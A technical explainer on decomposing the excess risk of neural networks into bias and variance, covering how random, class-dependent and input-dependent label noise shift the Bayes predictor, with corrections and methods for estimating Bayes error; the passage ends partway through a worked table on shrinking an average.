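# Splitting the excess risk of neural networks into bias and variance under label noise

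## Risk, Bayes risk and excess risk

The excess risk of a predictor is the amount by which its average error on new examples exceeds the lowest average error any predictor could reach. Statisticians split it into bias, the systematic part of the error, and variance, the part that changes when the predictor is retrained on new data. For regression, where the predictor outputs a number, the split takes a few lines of algebra. For classification, where it outputs a category, there are several competing versions of the split, and wrong labels in the training data complicate all of them.

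### Loss and risk

A learning problem consists of inputs and labels. The input x might be a photograph or the floor area of a house, and the label y is what the predictor should output, such as "cat" or a price. Learning theory assumes that each pair (x, y) is drawn at random from a fixed, unknown distribution, and that the examples a predictor is later used on come from the same distribution. Bach (2020) notes in *Learning theory from first principles* that these assumptions never hold in practice, but adopts them, as most of the theory does.

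A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures the error of the prediction f(x) when the label is y. Regression usually uses the squared error, (f(x) − y)², and classification usually uses the misclassification loss, which equals 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. The risk R(f) is the expected loss on a new example, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], so under the misclassification loss it is the probability of a mistake. The training error is the average loss over the training examples, and it can be far below the risk.

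### The best possible predictor

Even someone who knew the whole distribution would make errors, because the same input can come with different labels. According to Bach, this happens because labellers disagree and because labels depend on things the input does not record. For example, two houses with the same floor area can sell for different prices.

For each input, the Bayes predictor, f⋆, outputs whatever has the smallest expected loss given that input. *Lecture notes* (Blanchard, 2025) proves that no predictor has lower risk, since a predictor that does at least as well as its rivals at every input also does at least as well on average. The risk of f⋆ is the Bayes risk, R⋆, and the excess risk of any predictor f is R(f) − R⋆, which cannot be negative. Excess risk compares f with every possible function, including functions that the network could never represent.

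For squared error the Bayes predictor is the conditional mean, the average label among examples with that input. To see why, fix an input x, write m for the mean label there, and let c be some candidate prediction. Then

E[(Y − c)² | x] = E[(Y − m)² | x] + (m − c)².

The cross term from expanding the square, 2(m − c)·E[Y − m | x], vanishes because deviations from a mean average to zero. Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c = m. Averaging over inputs shows that the Bayes risk is the average variance of the label around its conditional mean, and that the excess risk of f is E[(f(X) − f⋆(X))²], the mean squared distance between f and the Bayes predictor. The rest of the theory uses both facts.

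If an input's label is 2 or 4 with equal probability, the Bayes predictor outputs 3 and always has a squared error of 1. A predictor that outputs 3.5 has a squared error of 2.25 when the label is 2 and 0.25 when it is 4, for an average of 1.25. Its excess risk at that input is 0.25, the squared distance from 3.5 to 3.

For misclassification risk with two classes, let the class probability η(x) be the probability that the true label is positive given x. Predicting "positive" is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and predicting "negative" is wrong with probability η(x). The Bayes predictor therefore picks the likelier class, and the Bayes risk is the average of min(η(X), 1 − η(X)). Picking the other class at x increases the error probability there by |2η(x) − 1|. For example, at a point with η(x) = 0.9, the Bayes predictor predicts "positive" and errs with probability 0.1, while a predictor that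 chooses "negative" errs with probability 0.9, so its excess error is 0.8. The excess error of the other class is only 0.1 when η(x) = 0.55, and it is zero when η(x) = 0.5 because both predictions are optimal.

The two losses treat a near miss very differently. Suppose a network outputs an estimate of η(x), and a user turns it into a class by checking whether it exceeds one half. If the labels are coded 0 and 1, the Bayes predictor for squared error is η(x) itself, so the same output has an excess risk under each loss. With η(x) = 0.9:

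| Network's output | Excess squared error | Excess misclassification error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.1225 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.8 |

When an estimated class probability drifts from 0.55 to 0.45, the squared error barely changes, but the predicted class flips. A drift that stays on one side of one half has no effect on the misclassification error. Most of the difficulty in extending bias and variance to classification comes from this jump at one half.

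### How a network learns

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. Training adjusts the weights, which start at random values. The width is the number of units in a layer, so a wider network has more weights. The usual training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly computes the loss on a small random batch of training examples and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers that loss. One pass through the training set is an epoch. The engineer may stop training once the error on held-out examples has failed to improve for some number of epochs (early stopping), or continue until the network reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones (interpolation).

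Large networks can fit their training data perfectly even when every label is random. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed this in image experiments with stochastic gradient descent, without changing its settings. With partly corrupted labels the fit was still perfect, and the error on new examples rose towards 90 per cent, the error of random guessing among ten classes, as the corrupted share approached one. Yet when the labels are correct, networks of this kind reach both low training error and low test error, which is the puzzle behind *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026).

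So we can infer very little about excess risk from a perfect fit to the training data. Blanchard gives an extreme example in which the labels are coin flips unrelated to the input. A function that memorises the training set has zero training error and a risk of one half. Every predictor has a risk of one half on this problem, including the Bayes predictor, so the memoriser's excess risk is zero. The gap between training and test error does not measure excess risk, even when it looks like severe overfitting.

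### Wrong labels in the training data

Label noise is random error in the labels. In regression it is a random number with variance σ² added to the true value; in classification it changes the class. Frénay and Verleysen (2014), in *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, distinguish an example's true label from its observed label, the one in the data, because noise affects only the observed label. Roughly 5 per cent of labels in real datasets are wrong, according to studies cited in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026), and even MNIST and ImageNet, two standard image benchmarks, contain errors.

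The simplest kind of label noise has the same error rate for every example. Frénay and Verleysen compare it to an absent-minded professor who occasionally gives a wrong answer, regardless of the question. With two classes, the flip rate ρ is the probability that the observed label differs from the true one.

In the next kind of label noise, the error rate depends on the true class. One example is a medical study that compares patients with healthy controls. Doctors can justify a biopsy for the patients, but it is too invasive for the controls. The controls get a less accurate test instead, so the label errors are concentrated among them.

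The label noise rate can also depend on the input. Speech recognition software confuses words that sound alike far more often than other words, and people labelling photographs make the most mistakes on ambiguous ones.

The amount of label noise that can be tolerated depends on whether the flip rate is uniform or varies by class. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) requires a uniform flip rate below one half, since at one half the labels carry no information. When the rate depends on the class, the usual condition is only that the two rates sum to less than one. For example, if 60 per cent of positives and 20 per cent of negatives are mislabelled, then 40 per cent of true positives and 20 per cent of true negatives are labelled positive. The label is still informative, even though most positives are mislabelled.

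The names for the kinds of label noise vary between papers. Frénay and Verleysen call the three kinds "noisy completely at random", "noisy at random" and "noisy not at random". Diochnos uses the same terms but includes input-dependent random noise in "noisy at random" and reserves "noisy not at random" for corruption by an adversary. The noise rate is also ambiguous when there are more than two classes. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines it as the probability that a label is wrong. The random-label experiments above replaced each label, with some probability, by a class drawn uniformly from all classes. With ten classes, one replacement in ten on average restores the correct label, so a corruption probability of 20 per cent gives 18 per cent wrong labels.

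Most theory and algorithms assume that label errors do not depend on the input, largely because input-dependent errors are hard to model. Frénay and Kabán (2014) wrote in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* that the literature had not settled which kind of label noise is the most realistic, or when.

Under label noise, test error can also be measured against either the true labels or the observed ones. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, show eight web-scraped images labelled as chihuahuas, four of which are muffins. A classifier that tells every dog from every muffin scores 100 per cent against the true labels and 50 per cent against the observed ones. Diochnos uses "risk" for error against true labels and "disagreement rate" for error against labels that may be corrupt. Here "risk" covers both, so any excess risk must be specified as "on true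 labels" or "on observed labels". The distinction matters all the more because corrupted test labels also change the Bayes risk.

### What stays and what varies

Bach points out that the risk of a trained predictor is itself random, because the predictor depends on a random training set. A neural network's risk also depends on its random starting weights and the random order of its batches. If we fix the architecture, the amount of data and the training procedure, and train the network many times, each time on a fresh sample with fresh label errors, part of the excess risk will appear in every run and the rest will vary from run to run.

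If all ten retrained networks call the earlier point with η(x) = 0.9 negative, each has an excess error of 0.8 there, and so does their average. Retraining does not help, because all ten runs share the cause of the mistake. If instead nine networks call the point positive and one calls it negative because of a few flipped labels nearby, the average excess error is 0.08. All of it comes from that one network, and a majority vote among the ten would remove it. The bias is, roughly, the loss between the Bayes predictor and the average prediction over such retrainings, and the variance is the average loss between that average prediction and a single network's.

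An engineer cannot tell from a network's total excess error which of these situations applies, and the remedies differ. Longer training usually helps a network that has not yet learned the pattern, but it also gives the network time to fit wrong labels. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026) analyses a simplified network that learns only its last layer. In that network, the bias fell steadily during training whatever the noise level, the variance built up, and stopping early helped when the noise was large. In the experiments of *TPV* (2025), short for test prediction variance, wider networks gave test predictions that varied less under label noise and had lower test loss, even though more weights mean more capacity to memorise.

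An engineer has to choose network size and training time together, and needs some idea of the label noise to do so. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) varied both network width and the share of random labels in image-classification experiments, averaging over ten random seeds. Wide networks did best with early stopping when 10 per cent of the labels were random, but networks of the same widths reached their lowest test error at the end of training when 2.5 to 5 per cent were random.

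## The Bayes risk when labels are corrupted

True labels and observed labels each have their own Bayes predictor and Bayes risk. Engineers usually care about the true labels, but training uses only the observed ones, so with enough data a good learning method approaches the Bayes predictor for observed labels. The harm from label noise depends on how far that predictor is from the Bayes predictor for true labels.

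### Regression with zero-mean noise

Suppose the observed label is Ỹ = Y + ε, where the error ε has variance σ² and averages zero whatever the input and the true value. The average observed label at each input then equals the average true label, so both targets have the same Bayes predictor. For any predictor f,

E[(f(X) − Ỹ)²] = E[(f(X) − Y)²] + σ²,

because the cross term averages to zero. Every predictor's risk rises by σ², and so does the Bayes risk, which leaves the excess risk where it was. Take the input whose label is 2 or 4 with equal probability, and add noise with σ² = 0.5. The Bayes predictor still outputs 3, and its risk goes from 1 to 1.5. The risk of a predictor that outputs 3.5 goes from 1.25 to 1.75, so its excess risk is 0.25 on either kind of label. In the bias–variance split for squared error, the added σ² belongs to the intrinsic noise.

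These results assume that the label errors average to zero. Toner and Storkey describe an agent who adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to every training and held-out label. If the amounts are uniformly distributed, the Bayes predictor for the observed labels is 0.5 too high everywhere, and its excess risk on the true labels is 0.25. More data will not help, and neither will early stopping, because the held-out labels contain the same error.

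### Two classes with a uniform flip rate

With two classes, let the flip rate ρ be uniform and below one half, and let R be a classifier's risk on true labels. The classifier disagrees with an observed label in two cases: it is wrong and the label did not flip, which has probability R(1 − ρ), or it is right and the label flipped, which has probability (1 − R)ρ. Adding them gives

observed-label risk = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × true-label risk.

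Since 1 − 2ρ is positive, the classifier with the lowest true-label risk also has the lowest observed-label risk. The Bayes classifier therefore stays the same, and every excess risk is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ.

For example, let ρ = 0.2 and let the Bayes error on true labels be 0.05. The Bayes error on observed labels is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23. A classifier with a true error of 0.10 has an observed error of 0.26. Its excess risk is 0.05 on true labels but only 0.03 on observed ones. Random flips also make each test result less reliable, so measuring this smaller excess with the same relative precision takes about six times as many test examples, even if the Bayes error is known. An observed error of 0.2 would mean a perfect classifier. (Networks that fit every wrong label can also have an error near the flip rate, but on true labels, which is a real failure.)

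With c classes and errors equally likely to land on any wrong class, the factor 1 − 2ρ becomes 1 − cρ/(c − 1), where ρ is the probability of a wrong label. Toner and Storkey checked this on MNIST with 36 per cent wrong labels, for which the factor is 0.6. They plotted a network's accuracy on true labels against its accuracy on observed labels after every epoch, and the points fell almost exactly on the predicted line. In a ten-class problem, the factor reaches zero when 90 per cent of the labels are wrong, at which point an input's observed label is equally likely to be any class.

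Random flips preserve the expected ordering of classifiers, and Diochnos uses this to justify empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the classifier with the fewest errors on the training set. The rule still works with flipped labels if the sample is large enough. The sample has to grow as ρ approaches one half, because the differences between the classifiers' expected errors on the noisy labels shrink.

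The class survives uniform flips, but the probability does not. The chance that the observed label is positive is

η̃(x) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)η(x),

which lies closer to one half than η(x) does. Mücke and Steinwart (2019), in *Global Minima of DNNs*, note that if the classes are coded −1 and +1, the sign of the average label is a Bayes classifier. Flips multiply that average by 1 − 2ρ, which keeps its sign and changes its size. At ρ = 0.2, a network that learned the observed distribution perfectly would output 0.74 for an input with η(x) = 0.9.

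Flipping labels at rate ρ shifts every probability cut-off except one half. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved that a cut-off t on true probabilities corresponds to t + ρ(1 − 2t) on observed ones. Suppose a clinic wants to refer every patient whose probability of disease exceeds 0.1. With ρ = 0.2, the matching cut-off on observed probabilities is 0.26. If the clinic kept its cut-off at 0.1, it would refer everybody, because no observed probability is below 0.2.

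### Flips that depend on the class

Suppose that 40 per cent of positives and 10 per cent of negatives carry the wrong label. An input x is then labelled positive with probability 0.6η(x) + 0.1(1 − η(x)), or 0.5η(x) + 0.1. This exceeds one half only when η(x) exceeds 0.8, so the best classifier for the observed labels predicts "positive" only for inputs that are more than 80 per cent likely to be truly positive.

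| True class probability η(x) | Observed, 20% of all labels flipped | Observed, 40% of positives and 10% of negatives flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.375 |
| 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

At η(x) = 0.7 this classifier chooses the less likely class, and its excess error on true labels is 0.4, although its excess risk on observed labels is zero. It makes this mistake only when η(x) is between 0.5 and 0.8, so it would have no excess error on true labels in a dataset where every input has a near-certain class.

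*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues) gives the general threshold as (1/2 − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), where ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the flip rates of positives and negatives. In the earlier example, with 60 per cent of positives and 20 per cent of negatives mislabelled, the threshold is 1.5. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the best classifier for the observed labels never predicts "positive".

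The same paper gives two corrections. The first moves the threshold back by weighting the two kinds of mistake differently. With flip rates of 0.4 and 0.1, a mistake on an observed positive has weight 0.65 and a mistake on an observed negative has weight 0.35. The classifier then predicts "positive" when the observed probability exceeds 0.35, which happens exactly when η(x) exceeds 0.5. Natarajan and colleagues proved that the weighted risk on observed labels is a constant plus a fixed multiple of the ordinary risk on true labels, so minimising one minimises the other. The weights depend on the flip rates, which engineers rarely know, but they are set by a single number that can be tuned on held-out data.

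The second correction replaces the loss with one whose average over the random flips equals the loss on the true label. With a uniform flip rate of 0.2, a prediction scores −1/3 if it matches the observed label and 4/3 if it does not. A correct prediction then averages 0.8 × (−1/3) + 0.2 × 4/3 = 0, which is its loss on the true label. These scores are further apart than the original 0 and 1, and the gap grows as the flip rates rise, so the method removes bias but increases variance.

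### Why replacing classes adds bias

It is tempting to treat a changed class as the classification version of the added number ε, but that is wrong for squared error. Represent a class by a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. Take ten classes, and redraw 20 per cent of the labels uniformly from all ten, as in the random-label experiments described earlier. For an image that is certainly a cat, the average observed vector has 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82 in the cat position and 0.02 in each of the other nine. Its squared distance from the true vector is

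0.18² + 9 × 0.02² = 0.036.

A network that minimises squared error on unlimited data with these corrupted labels will output 0.82 for "cat" instead of 1. If bias is measured as the squared distance between the average prediction and the Bayes predictor for true labels, the corruption has added 0.036 of bias. The noise would have zero mean only if this distance were zero.

Corruption also adds variance. A wrong label is at squared distance 2 from the right one, and 18 per cent of labels are wrong, so the average squared distance between observed and true vectors is 0.36. Of this, 0.036 is the systematic shift and 0.324 is scatter around the shifted average. If a predictor averages the labels of the k training images most similar to a new one, and all of these images are really cats, its expected squared error is 0.036 from bias plus 0.324/k from variance. The two terms are equal at k = 9,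 and bias is larger when k is above 9. When a share p of labels is redrawn, the bias term is 0.9p², so halving p cuts it to a quarter.

The shift does not change the predicted class, since 0.82 is still by far the largest entry. The ideal predictor's misclassification risk therefore stays the same, but its squared error on true labels changes. On observed labels it has no bias, because the shifted vector is the Bayes predictor there. Whether label noise "only adds variance" therefore depends on the loss and the choice of test labels.

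### Errors that depend on the input

Flips that depend on the input but not on the class are less harmful than they look. If the flip rate at x is ρ(x), the observed probability is ρ(x) + (1 − 2ρ(x))η(x), which stays on the same side of one half as long as ρ(x) < 1/2 everywhere. Menon and colleagues proved that for any classifier

excess risk on true labels ≤ excess risk on observed labels / (1 − 2ρ_max),

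where ρ_max is the highest flip rate at any input. If the worst inputs have a flip rate of 0.4, the excess on true labels is at most five times the excess on observed labels. So a method that converges to the best classifier for observed labels also converges to the best one for true labels.

Observed labels can still rank two imperfect classifiers in the wrong order. Suppose the input determines the true label, half the inputs are easy to label and have no flips, and the other half are hard and have a flip rate of 0.4. Classifier A errs only on 10 per cent of the easy inputs, and classifier B errs only on 30 per cent of the hard inputs. Their errors on true labels are 0.05 and 0.15. On observed labels, however, B's mistakes count for only a fifth as much, and the errors are 0.25 for A and 0.23 for B. An engineer with only observed test labels would therefore choose B, although it makes three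 times as many mistakes on true labels.

Toner and Storkey proved that uniform, symmetric noise is the only kind that preserves the accuracy ranking for every set of classifiers and every data distribution. They also trained decision trees of increasing depth on data with 42 per cent of labels swapped between particular pairs of classes. The depth with the best accuracy on observed labels had a true accuracy 18 per cent below that of the best depth. For a neural network trained on the same data, the two accuracies peaked at almost the same epoch. Toner and Storkey acknowledge that their theory does not explain why networks fare so much better.

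When the flip rate depends on the input and the class together, even the Bayes classifier can change. The cleanest result here is a theorem of Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*. Let ρ₁(x) and ρ₀(x) be the flip rates of positives and negatives at x, and assume that they sum to less than one. Leaving aside inputs where η(x) is exactly one half, the Bayes classifiers for true and observed labels agree at x when

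(ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x)) / [(2η(x) − 1)(1 − ρ₀(x) − ρ₁(x))] < 1.

The numerator is the difference between the two flip rates. The denominator is the certainty of the true class, 2η(x) − 1, times the signal that remains in the labels, which is one minus the sum of the flip rates. With flip rates of 0.4 and 0.1, the condition becomes 0.3/[0.5(2η(x) − 1)] < 1. For likely positives this means η(x) > 0.8, as before. For likely negatives the left side is negative, so the condition always holds.

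The second part of the theorem turns agreement into a bound on risk. Suppose that at almost every input the two flip rates sum to at most 2ρ*, with ρ* < 1/2, and that the ratio above is at most some a* < 1. Then for every classifier, however it was trained,

excess risk on true labels ≤ excess risk on observed labels / [(1 − 2ρ*)(1 − a*)].

If the flip rates stay the same and every likely positive in the dataset has η(x) ≥ 0.95, then 2ρ* = 0.5 and a* = 2/3, so the factor is 6. Without the condition on the ratio, the bound has another term, the true-label excess risk of the observed-label Bayes classifier, which does not shrink with more data.

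The theorem describes the target but does not guarantee that a learning method will reach it. Cannings and colleagues showed that k-nearest neighbours, which takes a vote among the k closest training examples, reaches it if k grows suitably with the sample, and that the support vector machine reaches it for inputs in a bounded region. Linear discriminant analysis usually does not, unless the two classes are equally common, because it fits one Gaussian to each class and flipped labels mix the two. In their simulation, nine tenths of the examples belonged to one class, the flip rate was 0.3 and the Bayes error was 7.0 per cent. With more data, k-nearest neighbours and the support vector machine approached the Bayes error, while linear discriminant analysis settled above it, although it had done especially well on clean labels. Some of the error that seems to come from label noise can therefore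 come from the model's assumptions.

Small amounts of noise are dangerous where η(x) is close to one half, because the denominator of the ratio in the theorem is then close to zero and even a slight asymmetry in the noise can reverse the best class. Labellers' mistakes on these ambiguous inputs change the best class only if they favour one side. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution in Feature Space* (Oyen et al., 2022) reports a consistent result. With ten classes, the Bayes classifier withstands uniform noise until 90 per cent of labels are wrong, but the tipping point can be as low as 50 per cent when errors depend on the class. When errors concentrate near the boundary between classes, accuracy can fall even at low noise rates.

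### When ignoring the noise is nearly optimal

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, asked how well any method can do if it sees only observed labels and knows nothing about the noise. Their answer uses the relative signal strength, which with two classes is (η̃(x) − 1/2)/(η(x) − 1/2), or zero if that is negative. This is the ratio of the truly more likely class's margin among observed labels to its margin among true labels. Under a uniform flip rate of 0.2 it is 0.6 everywhere. With flip rates of 0.4 and 0.1 it is 0.125 at η(x) = 0.9, and zero at η(x) = 0.7, where the observed labels favour the wrong class.

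Consider all problems with K classes in which the signal strength exceeds κ on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs. Zhu and colleagues proved that no method trained on n observed labels can guarantee an expected excess risk on true labels below

ε(K − 1)/K + a term of order 1/(κ√n).

The first term does not depend on n, because on the weak inputs the observed labels may favor the wrong class, and we cannot tell from the data whether they do. The second term is the usual finite-sample error, larger by a factor of 1/κ because the labels are less informative.

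They then showed that empirical risk minimisation with no adjustment for noise has an expected excess risk of at most ε plus a term of order √(V/n)/κ, up to logarithmic factors. This nearly matches the lower bound. The upper bound holds if the method finds the classifier with the fewest training errors and the set it searches contains the Bayes classifier for observed labels. V measures the capacity of that set, roughly how many inputs it can label in arbitrary ways, and the upper bound is useful only when V is much smaller than n.

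Ignoring the noise can be nearly optimal even though reweighting the mistakes removes the error from class-dependent flips, because the two results assume the engineer knows different things. Reweighting works because the engineer knows that the flip rates depend only on the class, and can estimate or tune them. The lower bound is for the worst case over all kinds of noise, including kinds for which the same reweighting would increase the error. An engineer who has good reason to believe the noise is class-dependent, or who has some clean labels, can do better than the lower bound.

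Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, reached a similar conclusion with a cruder measure. They bounded the gap in risk between training on observed labels and training on true ones. For misclassification, the upper bound is three times the largest sum of the two flip rates, plus a term that vanishes with more data. They also proved a lower bound proportional to the average noise rate. But with a uniform flip rate of 0.2, the sum is 0.4 and the upper bound exceeds 1, so it doesn't constrain an error probability, even though the Bayes classifier is unchanged. Signal strength is the better guide because it depends on whether the most likely class at each input stays the most likely after corruption, and the number of wrong labels can be a poor indicator of that.

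Zhu and colleagues also worked out which kinds of noise leave the best class unchanged at every input. If each input's true class is certain, the best class is unchanged as long as the true class remains the most common observed label there, so with ten classes up to 90 per cent of labels may be wrong. If true classes can be uncertain, only symmetric noise leaves the best class unchanged for every distribution, because when two classes are almost tied, any preference for one wrong class over another can change which label is observed most often.

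Real labelling errors seem to lie between these cases. CIFAR-10N is a set of small photographs in ten classes, labelled by people, and in its noisiest version 40 per cent of the labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues estimated that a wrong class is the most likely observed label for no more than about 4 per cent of images. They compared the probabilities from two simple classifiers, one trained on clean labels and one on noisy labels, so the estimate depends on how good those classifiers are.

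Most networks do not meet the conditions of the theorem. A large network can fit any labels, which makes V too large for the bound to be informative. In the experiments, a 50-layer network trained from scratch got steadily worse as noise increased. But a linear classifier, fitted without any correction for noise to image features from a network trained without these labels, stayed nearly as accurate as the noise rose. It reached 95.71 per cent on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, against 96.34 for the best specialised method, and 83.17 per cent on the 100-class version, against 73.79. Much of this accuracy must be due to the borrowed features, since accuracy without noise depends entirely on their quality. The support for the theory comes from how little the accuracy changed as noise increased.

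### Estimating the Bayes error of a real dataset

The Bayes error of a real dataset is unknown, so an engineer cannot tell how much of a network's error is excess. One way to estimate it uses soft labels, which give a probability for each input instead of a class. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida et al., 2022) proposes averaging min(η(x), 1 − η(x)), the Bayes error at each input, over a sample of soft labels. The estimate is right on average if the soft labels are exact. It requires neither a network nor the inputs, which helps when the inputs are private medical records.

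Exact soft labels do not exist, however, and the usual substitute, the share of human labellers who chose each class, makes the estimate too low on average. With one labeller per image, the share is always 0 or 1, so the estimated Bayes error is zero whatever its true value. With two labellers and η(x) = 0.7, the labellers disagree 42 per cent of the time, and the average estimate at that input is 0.21 when it should be 0.3. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, proved that this shortfall shrinks much faster as labellers are added than earlier theory suggested, if η(x) is far from 0.5 for most inputs. For 10,000 images with about 50 labellers each, their upper bound on the shortfall is 0.00276, compared with 0.557 from the earlier theory. The new bound is still more than five times the error rate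 of the best classifier on the same images, so it remains loose for very easy tasks.

The larger problem is that the soft labels may describe a different task. The curators of CIFAR-10, the source of CIFAR-10N's images, searched the web for each class name and shrank the full-size pictures they found to 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10H is a set of soft labels for the CIFAR-10 test images, from people who saw only the shrunken versions and so were less certain. When Ushio and colleagues merged the ten classes into animals and non-animals, the Bayes error they estimated from these soft labels was higher than the 0.05 per cent test error of a Vision Transformer. That would be impossible if both figures concerned the same labels, but the estimate was for the labels people would give to the small images, and the network's error was for the original labels.

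Ushio and colleagues showed that calibrating the soft labels is not enough to estimate the Bayes error correctly. Soft labels are calibrated when, for example, about 70 per cent of the images labelled "70 per cent animal" are animals. If half the images are animals and every image is perfectly clear, a soft label of 0.5 for every image is calibrated, but the estimated Bayes error is 0.5 when the true value is 0.

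Isotonic calibration also uses the order of the soft labels. It sorts the images by soft label, takes one ordinary label (0 or 1) for each, and finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities closest to them in squared error. If four images in order have the labels 0, 1, 0 and 1, the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the estimated Bayes error is 0.25. If the distorted soft labels rank the images in the same order as the true probabilities, the estimate converges to the true Bayes error, with an error of order n^(−1/3). Random noise in the soft labels adds an error proportional to the size of the noise. On CIFAR-10, the calibrated estimates were far more plausible than the uncalibrated one.

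The method treats the ordinary labels as draws from the true distribution. If some of them are flipped, the estimate converges to the Bayes error on the observed labels, which is 0.23 in the earlier example, instead of the Bayes error on the true labels, which is 0.05. An engineer who mistook 0.23 for the lowest achievable error on true labels would stop improving a classifier too early.

We can't check an estimate of the Bayes error directly, but the relation between observed and true risk allows an indirect check. Renggli and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, add label noise to a dataset and see whether the estimate rises as it should. With two classes, flipping 20 per cent of labels changes the Bayes error to 0.2 + 0.6 times its old value. The old value is unknown but lies between zero and the error u of the best existing classifier,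 so the new one must lie between 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.6u. This range narrows as more noise is added, and an estimator that always returns the same small number soon falls outside it. Ushio and colleagues used this test to compare calibration methods on six datasets. Isotonic calibration was among the best on most of them. On a set of clothing images its penalty was 0.0024, compared with 0.088 for beta calibration, a popular alternative.

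The follow-up *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) extended the approach to other measures of error. When one class is rare, a classifier that always predicts the common class can have a tiny error rate, so practitioners often use the balanced error, the average of the error rates within each class. The paper showed that the lowest possible balanced error is the average of ½ min(η(X)/θ, (1 − η(X))/(1 − θ)), where θ is the share of positives. The estimate converges at the same n^(−1/3) rate as before, but the error bound is divided by the share of the rarer class, so it is weakest for the datasets with a rare class, which are the ones that call for this measure. In simulations with 10,000 points, the calibrated estimates came close to the known optimum, while estimates from the distorted soft labels missed it by about ten times the width of their confidence intervals.

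Balanced error has another advantage: label flips that depend only on the class do not change its best classifier. This does not hold when flips depend on the input, and Menon and colleagues proved that only the plain error rate keeps its best classifier in that case. The soft-label estimators in both papers by Ushio and colleagues are also limited to two classes, which is why CIFAR-10 was reduced to distinguishing animals from vehicles.

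## Bias and variance for squared error

For squared error, the expected excess risk equals the squared bias plus the variance. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) traces the idea of a tradeoff between the two to statistics in the early 1950s. *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) applied the idea to neural networks and made a claim about network size that its own measurements only partly supported.

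### Deriving the identity

Fix an input x. Let Y be a test label at x and f⋆ the Bayes predictor's output there, which is the mean of Y. Let f be the prediction of one trained network, and f̄ the average of f over many trainings, each on a fresh training set of the same size. (The repetitions may also redraw the starting weights. The algebra is the same either way.) Then

Y − f = (Y − f⋆) + (f⋆ − f̄) + (f̄ − f).

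Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross terms:

(Y − f)² = (Y − f⋆)² + (f⋆ − f̄)² + (f̄ − f)²
+ 2(Y − f⋆)(f⋆ − f̄) + 2(f⋆ − f̄)(f̄ − f) + 2(Y − f⋆)(f̄ − f).

We now average over the test label and the repeated trainings. The factor f⋆ − f̄ is fixed. The term 2(Y − f⋆)(f⋆ − f̄) therefore averages to zero, since f⋆ is the mean of Y, and 2(f⋆ − f̄)(f̄ − f) averages to zero, since f̄ is the mean of f.

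The last cross term, 2(Y − f⋆)(f̄ − f), needs an assumption. Both factors are random, and two quantities that each average to zero can have a product that does not. If the test label and the trained network are independent given x, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, which is zero. A test example drawn separately from the training set meets this condition. What remains is

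E[(Y − f)²] = E[(Y − f⋆)²] + (f⋆ − f̄)² + E[(f − f̄)²],

or expected squared error = intrinsic noise + squared bias + variance.

The identity fails on the training examples. Suppose a network reproduces every training label, including one equal to f⋆ + ε, where ε has variance σ². Its error on that example is zero. The noise and the variance are both σ², but the cross term is −2σ² and cancels them. With a fresh noisy label at the same input, the cross term is zero and the expected error is 2σ². A test set that contains copies of training examples with their noisy labels therefore makes the network's error look smaller than it would be on new data.

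Averaging the identity over inputs turns the intrinsic noise into the Bayes risk. Subtracting the Bayes risk from both sides leaves

expected excess risk = average squared bias + average variance.

Noisy test labels add σ² to the test error, and noisy training labels add to the variance by changing f. When the test labels are noiseless, only the second of these contributions remains. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Adlam and Pennington, 2020) uses noisy training labels and noiseless test labels, so its test error consists of squared bias and variance alone.

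The identity also holds when the label is a vector that encodes a class, because squared distance is a sum over coordinates and the argument applies to each one. But f⋆ must then be the Bayes predictor for the test labels, because replacing classes at random changes the Bayes predictor.

The variance is easier to measure than the squared bias. It is half the average squared difference between the predictions of two separately trained networks, so measuring it requires no test labels. Measuring the squared bias requires f⋆, which is almost never available for real data. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (Neal, Mittal and colleagues, 2018) follows the usual practice of using the test label Y in place of f⋆. The average of (Y − f̄)² is the squared bias plus the intrinsic noise, so this method overstates the bias when the test labels are noisy.

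### Shrinking an average

Suppose the quantity to predict is the constant 1, and the training set is four labels, each equal to 1 plus independent noise of variance 1. Their mean has expectation 1 and variance 1/4. A predictor that outputs c times this mean has an average prediction of c, so its squared bias is (1 − c)² and its variance is c²/4.

| c | Squared bias | Variance | Excess risk | Error on noisy test labels |
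|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
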